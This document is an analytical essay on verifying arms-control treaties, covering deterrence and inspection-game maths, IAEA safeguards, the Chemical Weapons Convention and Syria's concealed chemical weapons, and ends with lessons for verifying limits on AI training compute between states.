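Cheating has no expected net benefit when the probability of being caught, *p*, is at least *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the gain from cheating undetected and *c* is the loss from being caught. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, the probability must be at least 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent.

Detection must be much better when cheating offers a larger gain. If the gain were 20 and the loss still 4, inspectors would have to catch the cheat 83 per cent of the time. A system that adequately deters small violations could therefore be far too weak to deter breakout. Larger violations tend to leave more traces, so they are often easier to detect, but the improvement may not be enough to deter them.

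The loss also depends on what other governments do after they learn of a violation. Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective responses "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes". If the other parties punished only half the violators they caught, and the rest lost only what they had hoped to gain, the average loss in the example would fall from 4 to 2. The probability of detection would then have to rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

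The longer a secret programme runs, the more chances inspectors have to find it. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, and the years are independent, they have a 67 per cent chance of finding it within five years (1 − 0.8⁵). That is useful against a programme that needs a decade to succeed, but not against one that needs six months.

Nobody knows the true values of *b* and *c*, and the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". A leader who believes that a weapon is the only way to stay in power may be impossible to deter. The formula still shows that there is no single adequate level of detection, even for one treaty.

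### What inspectors can learn from a sample

Suppose a state declares 100 sites and inspectors visit 10 at random. If one site is breaking the rules, they have a 10 per cent chance of visiting it. If five are, they miss the violation only if all five are among the 90 sites they do not visit. The chance of that is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

So the inspectors have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one bad site. Finding one may be enough, since it would justify inspecting the other sites more closely.

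The IAEA turns this reasoning around to decide how many items to check. Imagine a store of 100 containers, each holding 1.6 kg of plutonium. To take a significant quantity of 8 kg, a cheat would have to empty at least five. The agency's formula for the number to check is

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up,

where *N* is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and *D* is the smallest number of containers the cheat must falsify. With *N* = 100 and *D* = 5, the inspectors need to check 5 containers for a 20 per cent chance of detection, 13 for 50 per cent and 37 for 90 per cent. To find a single empty container with 90 per cent probability, they would have to check 90. This is the practical reason for setting a threshold, because each step towards catching the smallest violations costs far more than the last.

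A clever cheat could take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers instead of emptying five, and still get 8 kg. Every container the inspectors opened would then be short, but only by 5 per cent, which a crude instrument would not detect. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick checks for missing material and a smaller number of precise measurements.

Random sampling also covers only the sites that the state has declared. If the state has a 101st site that it has not declared, inspectors have no chance of selecting it, however many declared sites they visit.

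### What happens when the alarm is wrong?

Inspectors could catch more cheats by treating smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but they would then wrongly accuse more states. For example, the books at plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid never balance exactly, because every measurement contains some error. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

Suppose the measurement errors at one plant follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and inspectors raise an alarm when more than 4 kg appears to be missing. If someone takes 8 kg, the alarm goes off about 98 per cent of the time. At a larger plant, the standard deviation might be 8 kg. If inspectors again set the alarm at two standard deviations, now 16 kg, the same theft triggers it only about 16 per cent of the time. Lowering the alarm threshold to 8 kg would raise detection to 50 per cent,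 but also raise the false alarm rate from about 2 to 16 per cent.

False alarms are especially troublesome when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inspected parties are cheating, and inspectors detect 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of honest parties. They will correctly suspect 18 cheats and wrongly suspect 49 of the 980 honest parties, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, will be right.

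A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would therefore punish an innocent party nearly three times out of four. The usual remedy is a second check. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 16 cheats and 2 or 3 honest parties will fail both checks, so about 87 per cent of those who fail twice will be cheats. Baker compares this to medical testing, in which doctors screen many people with a cheap test and then give a few a more precise one. The IAEA also keeps the false-alarm rate low from the start, generally at about 1 per cent in its statistical tests.

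Second checks take time, though, and a fast breakout may not allow enough of it. They can also leave many cases unresolved. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states covered by its strongest inspection rules. This left other governments with a good deal of uncertainty, though it is hardly evidence of 60 secret programmes.

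### Why some cheating remains

Inspectors choose where to look, and the state they are watching tries to guess their choice, so their chance of catching a cheat is not fixed, as we have assumed so far. Game theorists call this an inspection game. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced such games in the early 1960s with American-Soviet arms control in mind.

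The table below shows a simple version. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and an uncaught violation lowers it by 10. Inspections always reveal a violation in time to prevent harm. The state has the same payoffs as before.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −1, state −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −10, state +1 |

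No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always came, the state would comply and the inspections would waste money. If the inspector then stopped coming, the state would cheat, and the inspector would want to come back.

In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both therefore act unpredictably. The inspector comes just often enough to make the state indifferent between cheating and complying, which is 20 per cent of the time, as in the deterrence formula. The state cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between inspecting and staying away, which is 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and an average of 1 by staying away, since each undetected violation is a loss of 10. Governments do not choose at random, but the 10 per cent can also represent the share of cheats among many similar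 states.

We should expect some cheating even when both sides reason perfectly. The inspector could stop all cheating by inspecting every time, but with no cheating left to catch, the inspector would have no reason to keep paying for inspections.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, concluded that in games like this, heavier penalties lead to fewer inspections and no less cheating. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspector needs to come only 10 per cent of the time to keep the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state still cheats 10 per cent of the time, because that rate depends on the inspector's costs and not on the penalty. The inspector therefore misses 90 per cent of violations instead of 80 per cent.

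Cheaper inspections, by contrast, would reduce cheating. If the cost of an inspection fell from 1 to 0.5, the state could cheat only 5 per cent of the time before constant inspection became worthwhile. On this reasoning, spending on better verification technology may do more for compliance than making tougher threats.

Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being free to inspect less often when the penalty rises. If a treaty fixed the inspection rate at 15 per cent, a state facing a penalty of 4 would expect to gain 0.25 by cheating, while a state facing a penalty of 9 would expect to lose 0.5, so the heavier penalty would deter it. If the inspector could publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, the state would always comply, even with the original penalty of 4. The inspector would then lose about 0.2 per period on average, compared with an expected loss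 of 1 in the original game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this kind of commitment inspector leadership in *Inspection Games*.

International agencies can come close to such a commitment. Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed criteria that based inspections on the type of facility and the amount of nuclear material, regardless of its view of the state. But it now inspects declared sites less in states where it has found no sign of secret nuclear activity. This saves money, and it is the kind of relaxation Tsebelis's argument depends on.

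His result can fail in other ways too. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis debated whether a game played once by two players was adequate, and Bianco argued for a repeated one. Penalties can also hurt those who impose them, as trade sanctions do. If punishing a cheat lowered the payoff to the inspector's side by 4 in the example above, the equilibrium rate of cheating would rise from 10 to about 17 per cent, because the inspector would gain less from finding a violation.

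A limited number of inspections creates a further problem if the state can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who must spread a few visits over a longer period. The simplest case has two months and one visit. If the inspector comes in the first month, the state can safely cheat in the second. If not, the state knows the inspector will come in the second month, and complies. With a gain of 1 for undetected cheating and a penalty of 4 for being caught, the inspector should come in the first month with a probability of only one in six.

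Under von Stengel's general formula, a state that wants to cheat once in twelve months, with the same gain and penalty, has an expected profit of about 0.69 if the inspector has one visit, 0.22 with three and less than 0.01 with six. Six visits therefore remove nearly all the incentive to cheat, provided that the state cannot predict which six months will go unchecked. The agreements that cut American and Soviet missiles set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections.

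### What nuclear verification caught and missed

Baker's review of nuclear arms control up to early 2023 is a useful check on this theory. It covers the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and the bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures. But weaker earlier systems did fail, and the strongest ones have rarely been seriously challenged.

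The IAEA did best at declared facilities. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection arrangement for states without nuclear weapons. Deterrence is probably part of the reason, but not all of it. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, and it dropped the plan only because bombing had destroyed other equipment it needed.

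States that wanted a bomb generally built secret facilities. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Safeguards alone failed to reveal the secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The negotiators had not designed the safeguards to find secret facilities, partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them.

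Iraq was the worst failure. It ran a large secret programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and came close to making a weapon. The world learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors arrived with exceptional powers from the UN Security Council. This was far too late under either standard for setting the threshold, because the violation was already enormous and Iraq might well have finished a weapon without the war.

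Inspectors did better in North Korea. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, describes how investigations in 1992 revealed that the government was hiding information about its past production of nuclear material. The IAEA's first inspections had shown that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and American intelligence directed the agency to suspected secret sites. This gave other governments time to negotiate, more than a decade before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and an agreement that North Korea observed for several years probably slowed its programme. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons anyway.

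Most discoveries of undeclared nuclear facilities began with outside information rather than the IAEA's routine work. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be such facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq because of the war. The tips could come late, as when Western agencies told the IAEA about a suspected Syrian reactor only after Israel had bombed it. The IAEA then took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

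A government can dismiss a foreign intelligence report as propaganda, but it has more trouble explaining a sample taken by inspectors from an international agency. In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, at least some of which other states had pointed out.

A reform that followed the Iraqi failure made this possible. Since 1997, states have been able to adopt an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying one, although it denied wanting a bomb. The protocol's clean record is therefore encouraging but based on few cases. A system that caught only half of all serious violations would still have a one in four chance of catching the first two.

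In the American-Soviet treaties, it again mattered most how early violations were detected. The 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles allowed inspections only at declared sites, and each country relied on satellites and other intelligence to find anything elsewhere. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. According to American officials, the work had by then been going on for about five years. Testing continued for roughly two more years, and in 2019 Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's intermediate-range missiles before the treaty. Baker tentatively judges that monitoring was adequate. That seems right by the test of effective verification, although the dates come from the government that made the accusation, and the treaty still collapsed.

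Under that treaty, the Soviet Union had to eliminate its SS-23 missiles, but in 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), this was how the United States first learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. None of the three was a party to the treaty, so it was debatable whether the Soviet Union had broken it, but American monitoring had still missed missiles of a type the treaty banned in all three countries.

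Nuclear tests are easier to detect because an explosion sends out waves that distant instruments can pick up. A worldwide network, planned to have about 300 sensor stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The main doubtful case is a possible test in 1979, before the network existed.

Perfectly hidden violations would not appear in any of these records. Baker thinks there have probably been few of them. His reasons are that a state that wants to deter its enemies has reason to reveal a successful weapons programme, and that new governments often expose what their predecessors hid. The point about deterrence would apply less well to AI, because a state could use a secret model for research or intelligence without announcing it.

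Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of nuclear verification. The strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program persuaded governments to accept inspections they had previously resisted. An AI agreement might likewise begin with incomplete verification, as long as its members could strengthen it quickly. The nuclear rules were harder to strengthen, since each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately and some never did. The protocol also came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and an AI agreement may not have that long to recover from its first serious failure.

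## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention look for cheating?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can have inspectors sent at short notice to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. No government appears ever to have used this power, so in practice the search for cheating relies on a much larger system of declarations and routine inspections.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the convention's verification system. All member states meet in a Conference, which elects 41 of them to an Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

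### A ban defined by purpose

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep it. The Convention, in force since 1997, also bans developing, making, stockpiling and transferring chemical weapons. According to the treaty text in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and policing. The treaty uses this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of defining chemical weapons by a list of substances.

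Because of this rule, nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent of the Novichok family. States had added some Novichok agents to the treaty's lists two months earlier, but not this one. Using it was still illegal, since poisoning a politician is not a permitted purpose. *The CWC at 25*, a 2023 history of the treaty, concludes that lists alone cannot implement such a general ban.

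The same rule makes common chemicals hard to police. Waterworks disinfect with chlorine and factories make plastics from it, so the treaty does not list it. Chlorine becomes a weapon when someone intends to poison people with it, and inspectors cannot measure intent. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib, affecting twelve people they could name. An inspector who found that cylinder in a storeroom a week earlier would probably have had no reason to object. The quantity test helps when a state stockpiles far more chlorine than its industry could use, but a few cylinders are enough for an attack.

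### Declaring and destroying weapons

Each state must file its first declarations within 30 days of joining. It must list its chemical weapons and their exact locations, every plant it has used to make them since 1946, and any laboratory or test site built mainly to develop them. It need not mention weapons it buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

Inspectors then compare the weapons with the declaration. After that, the state may move them only to a destruction facility, where inspectors and instruments monitor the work. The state must also close its production plants within 90 days and eventually destroy them, unless the Conference lets it convert one to peaceful use. Inspectors may enter a converted plant at any time for the next ten years.

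Eight states declared stockpiles, and by 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, over 99 per cent of the declared total. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile that July, long after the treaty's deadline. But the percentage counts only declared weapons, so a state that hid half its stockpile could still reach 100 per cent.

### Watching the chemical industry

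Many factories could make ingredients for weapons, so the treaty also covers civilian industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains known warfare agents and some especially dangerous ingredients. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, and Schedule 2 falls between the two.

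A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals. In its guidance for companies, the UK government (2016) says these plants matter because their equipment is so versatile.

The table shows the annual quantities at which a site must be declared and at which it becomes open to routine inspection.

| Category | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (research and medical laboratories) | 100 g | All declared facilities |
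| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The separate thresholds for declarations and routine inspections spare smaller producers. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must file an annual declaration but receives no routine inspections, and one that makes 20 tonnes is exempt from both. States must also report how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they trade with each country, so the OPCW can compare one state's declared exports with another's declared imports. A mismatch may reveal an omission that neither declaration would show on its own.

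Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site can stay for up to 96 hours. They examine the equipment, check records and take samples to make sure the plant is not making undeclared chemicals from the schedules. Visits to Schedule 3 and other plants last at most 24 hours, and the inspectors may see records only if the state agrees that this would help. The state gets 48 hours' warning of a Schedule 2 inspection and five days' warning of the others. Five days is long enough to move drums and alter paperwork, though removing every trace of a chemical from the pipework would be harder.

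The treaty also limits how often inspectors can come. A Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other plant can receive at most two routine inspections a year under its category. For Schedule 3 and other plants combined, a state has to accept no more than three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive 20. If the OPCW chose sites purely at random, a single cheating plant in the larger state would have at most a 2 per cent chance of a visit that year.

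The OPCW has carried out 241 industry inspections a year since 2014, according to *The CWC at 25*, which expects considerable political opposition to any increase. More than half are at plants in the fourth category, which make chemicals that are not on any schedule. That seems sensible, since a cheat has good reason to avoid a plant already known for making a listed chemical.

The bigger weakness is that all these visits are to declared sites. The UK government describes the aim of an inspection as "essentially to verify the accuracy" of what the site has declared. The inspectors' samples can expose a declared factory that makes something it should not, but a secret factory can't be selected for a visit. As with secret nuclear sites, an intelligence agency usually has to find it, and a government must then decide what to do with the information.

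### Asking questions

The mildest option, under Article IX, is for a state that doubts another's compliance to request an explanation, and the other must reply within ten days. The first state can instead go through the Executive Council, which can have experts examine the evidence. If its doubts remain after 60 days, the state can seek a special session of the Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members.

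The treaty can oblige a government to reply by a deadline, but nobody can make the reply truthful, as the Navalny case shows. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put four specific questions to Russia. Russia responded quickly with a long collection of documents that addressed none of them, and it accused Britain, France, Germany and Sweden of misusing the treaty. That winter 55 states asked again and got no further. Russia had itself told Britain to use this procedure in 2018, after a Novichok attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

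### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections are meant for cases of suspected cheating. As *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* points out, any member can request one, but the OPCW cannot. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, so the inspection would go ahead even if 30 members opposed it.

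The inspected state may receive only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the site and, if it disputes where the site's boundary lies, another 72 hours to negotiate. It must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so a state that uses all the time allowed can delay their entry until five days after it receives notice.

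The negotiators tried to make the delay less useful to a cheating state. While inspectors wait, they can film the exits, take samples outside the boundary and examine departing vehicles, although they may not search people or private cars.

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their residues, so that inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the convention.

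The right to request a challenge inspection is, on paper, one of the strongest powers in arms control, but *The CWC at 25* reports that no state had used it in the treaty's first 25 years. There is no sign that any state has done so since, as of December 2026. The United States did not request one even when it repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first five years.

The usual explanations begin with the risks to the accusing state. It has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone removed the evidence in a private car, the accused state can present their report as proof of innocence. The Council must also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider charging it some of the cost. A government that challenges a rival can also expect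 a challenge in return.

These are good reasons for caution when suspicion is weak, but they matter less when a government is confident enough to use force. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a suspected chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions whether one of the targets was well chosen. Syria might have emptied the site or refused to admit the inspectors, but refusing would itself have violated the treaty, and Russia could not have vetoed the request.

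The power to request a challenge inspection can deter cheating even if it is never used, but nobody has requested one in 29 years, and a government planning a secret programme may reasonably conclude that nobody will. The OPCW also depends on its members to help find what others have hidden, and that help may be shrinking. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

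### From whether to who

The treaty has a separate procedure for suspected attacks. Inspectors can go to any affected area, including hospitals and refugee camps, to collect samples, interview witnesses and attend autopsies. They must deliver a final report within 30 days of returning. No state had formally requested such an investigation by 2023.

As evidence of attacks in Syria grew, the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, improvised two teams in 2014 under his general duty to uphold the treaty. A Fact-Finding Mission investigated suspected attacks, and the other team examined gaps in Syria's declaration. The mission could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible, and it blamed both government forces and insurgents for attacks. Russia vetoed the body's renewal three times, and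 it closed in late 2017.

Britain and other governments then sought to give the task to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. The poisoning of Skripal in March 2018 had given Britain its own reason to want attackers named. At a special session that June, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team, which investigates attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or found likely, except those that the UN-OPCW body had already covered.

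Russia and Syria led the opposition, arguing that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that the matter belonged to the Security Council. The treaty's text partly supports both sides. It has always required reports on alleged use to include any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons, but identifying a weapon's origin is different from naming the person or government that used it. The text is also unclear about who decides that a state has broken the rules. According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do so. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, writes that the attacks in Syria and on Skripal polarised the organisation's governing bodies, which led to the dispute over attribution.

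The new team's first report, issued in April 2020, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017 (Space War, *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks*, 2020). According to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on use. The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require.

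Attribution makes it harder for an attacker to deny responsibility convincingly. It does little to uncover a secret stockpile, since the team can begin work only after someone has used the weapons.

### What happens to a violator

When the Executive Council is concerned about a state's compliance, it can ask the state to fix the problem by a set date. If the state does not, Article XII allows the Conference to suspend some of the state's rights. For serious violations, the Conference can recommend collective measures, which Trapp notes cannot include force. The Conference must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If such a case is urgent, the Executive Council can bring it to them directly.

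These decisions normally need two-thirds majorities, so a violator's allies cannot easily block them. But the penalties are mild. The treaty forbids expelling a member, and only the Security Council, where any permanent member has a veto, can order sanctions that bind every state.

They can also be slow. The Conference took away Syria's vote in April 2021, four years after the attack on Lataminah. It restored the vote in July 2026, after the Assad government fell, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

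### What an AI agreement could borrow

Much of the routine system could carry over to limits on training compute. Governments could declare large data centres and inspectors could visit them, as with chemical plants. An agreement could also set separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, as the convention does. For example, developers could have to declare training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but inspectors would visit only those above 10²⁵ FLOP. States could report their trade in advanced chips, so that others could question any gap between one country's reported exports and another's reported imports. The convention also forbids members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and a similar rule for chips would give states a strong reason to join.

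Managed access may be the Convention's most useful idea for AI agreements. AI companies would want to hide their code and their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An inspector could learn whether a training run had exceeded the limit without seeing either, much as a chemical inspector can check a sample for listed substances without learning what else it contains. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that would automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code or suspicious network activity. Inspections would have to protect companies' secrets very well, because someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, while someone who learns a chemical factory's secrets still has to build a factory.

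The ban by purpose transfers less well to AI. It would suit limits on use, although, as with chlorine, inspectors would have little to see until someone misused a model. It would not suit a halt on dangerous capabilities, because developers' peaceful intentions would not address the fear that they will lose control of a system.

Destruction would also be harder to verify for AI models than for chemical weapons. Inspectors can watch a chemical stockpile burn, but a government that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy.

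The biggest difference is that states could have to give up much more under an AI agreement. Only eight members of the Convention declared a stockpile, and Schedule 1 chemicals have so little commercial use that a limit of one tonne per country costs industry almost nothing. A forbidden AI system might be both a military asset and the most valuable product a company could make. More governments would be tempted to cheat, and companies would resist inspections more strongly.

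An AI agreement should therefore not depend on challenge inspections that nobody dares to request. It could let the inspectorate start such inspections itself. Alternatively, it could require a fixed number each year, as the American-Soviet missile treaties did at declared sites, so that a visit to an undeclared building would no longer amount to an accusation.

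## What did Syria hide, and what did the treaty achieve there?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over a large arsenal, but it hid part of its programme and kept attacking its own towns with chemicals. After its government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors access to sites, archives and former weapons experts. Outsiders can now compare what Syria declared with what it had, which is rarely possible when a state cheats. The comparison is far from finished, but it already gives a fair idea of what the treaty achieved in Syria and why it did not achieve more.

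### Joining to avoid air strikes

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, an area of insurgent-held suburbs near Damascus. Governments still give different death tolls. In the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September, Denmark's delegate says more than 1,000 people died, while Britain's says more than 1,400. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces, while Syria and Russia blamed the insurgents.

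Syria had stayed out of the Convention for the sixteen years since it took effect, but now the United States was threatening to bomb it. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts that Syria joined to avoid the strikes, under pressure from both Russia and the United States. It acceded on 14 September, 24 days after the attack.

Syria is a strong example for supporters of the enforcement approach. But a government that signs only to avoid bombing has good reason to give up the weapons outsiders know about and keep the rest.

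On 27 September the Security Council passed resolution 2118, which required Syria to eliminate its programme. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone used chemical weapons there, the Council was to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. On paper, Syria faced a much heavier penalty than the Convention provides.

### What the government handed over

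Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. Members of the Convention usually destroy their weapons at home, but Syria was in a civil war, so resolution 2118 allowed other states to take the chemicals away and destroy them. A joint OPCW-UN mission worked in the country from October 2013 to September 2014, according to Trapp's *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (2015). By the time the mission ended, the declared chemicals had left Syria.

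Other states have since destroyed all of them. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that the Assad government declared. Both facts appear in the OPCW's monthly report of 24 May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*.

By July 2014 the deal had removed all the chemical weapons that Syria had declared, but the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, said that month that it had removed every chemical weapon in the country.

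### The attacks that followed

Government forces were using chlorine before the last of the declared chemicals had left Syria. The joint UN-OPCW investigation concluded that a government helicopter had attacked the town of Talmenes in April 2014, and that the government had used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

The OPCW's own attribution team has reported on seven incidents. It blamed the government for six and the jihadist group Islamic State for the other. Its latest report, from January 2026, covers an attack on Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier, on 1 October 2016. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder, which hit a system of caves.

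The Assad government always denied using chemical weapons and said it had given them all up. Russia defended it in the Security Council and called the charges "exaggerated and unjustifiable", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN, Western Countries*. Russia has held this position since Assad fell. In September 2026 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, spoke of "reasonable doubts" about the OPCW's findings and asked for "clear, verifiable evidence", The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports. He also reminded the Council that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, and that Islamic State had used chemical agents at Marea in 2015.

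Nebenzya is right about the armed groups, and OPCW investigators agree with him about Marea. But those groups had no air force, so they can't have carried out the attacks from helicopters and jets.

The new discoveries also count against the denials. UN Geneva (2026) reported that in May 2026 inspectors found a hidden cache that included rockets of the type that struck Ghouta. The United States identified these as Volcano rockets and said that bombs from the cache were M4000s, similar to those used in the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. The matching rockets do not prove who fired on Ghouta, but insurgents without aircraft would have had little use for aerial bombs.

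### How inspectors knew that something was missing

The sarin attacks gave inspectors strong evidence that Syria's declaration was false before the government fell. The declared chemicals left Syria in 2014, so to drop sarin in 2017, the government must have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. Either would violate the Convention.

The chlorine attacks were weaker evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete, because a government can buy chlorine for its waterworks without keeping a secret stockpile. For the same reason, removing the declared arsenal could not have stopped these attacks.

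The OPCW also checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews. Since 2014 it has listed 26 gaps or contradictions that Syria had to explain, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. According to the OPCW, the other 19 involve large quantities of chemical warfare agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

The Assad government was good at prolonging this process. By November 2020 the head of the OPCW had issued 86 monthly reports on Syria, and more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials had left some questions unanswered, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). The OPCW's Executive Council later described the whole period as "more than 11 years of obstruction".

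An unexplained gap could mean that a clerk lost a record or that the army hid a hundred bombs. To find out which, and to locate any missing material, inspectors needed to see places that Syria had not declared, but they did not know which ones. From 2016 the Executive Council had them inspect two sites of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, Barzah and Jamrayah, twice a year, but the bombs and rockets were found in other parts of the country.

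### What other governments did about it

The Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria, and later that year Russia's vetoes ended the joint investigation.

Some governments used force instead. In April 2017 the United States fired cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack on Khan Shaykhun had come from, and a year later it struck other sites with Britain and France. Reports of chemical attacks became rarer after that. The strikes may have contributed, but the Syrian government had also recaptured most of the Damascus suburbs it had been attacking.

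Russia had no veto at the OPCW, but the organisation moved slowly and had little to threaten Syria with. In July 2020, three months after its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on Lataminah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons for those attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and production sites, and settle every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this by the deadline.

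In April 2021 the Conference of member states suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The government still met none of the demands in the three and a half years before it fell.

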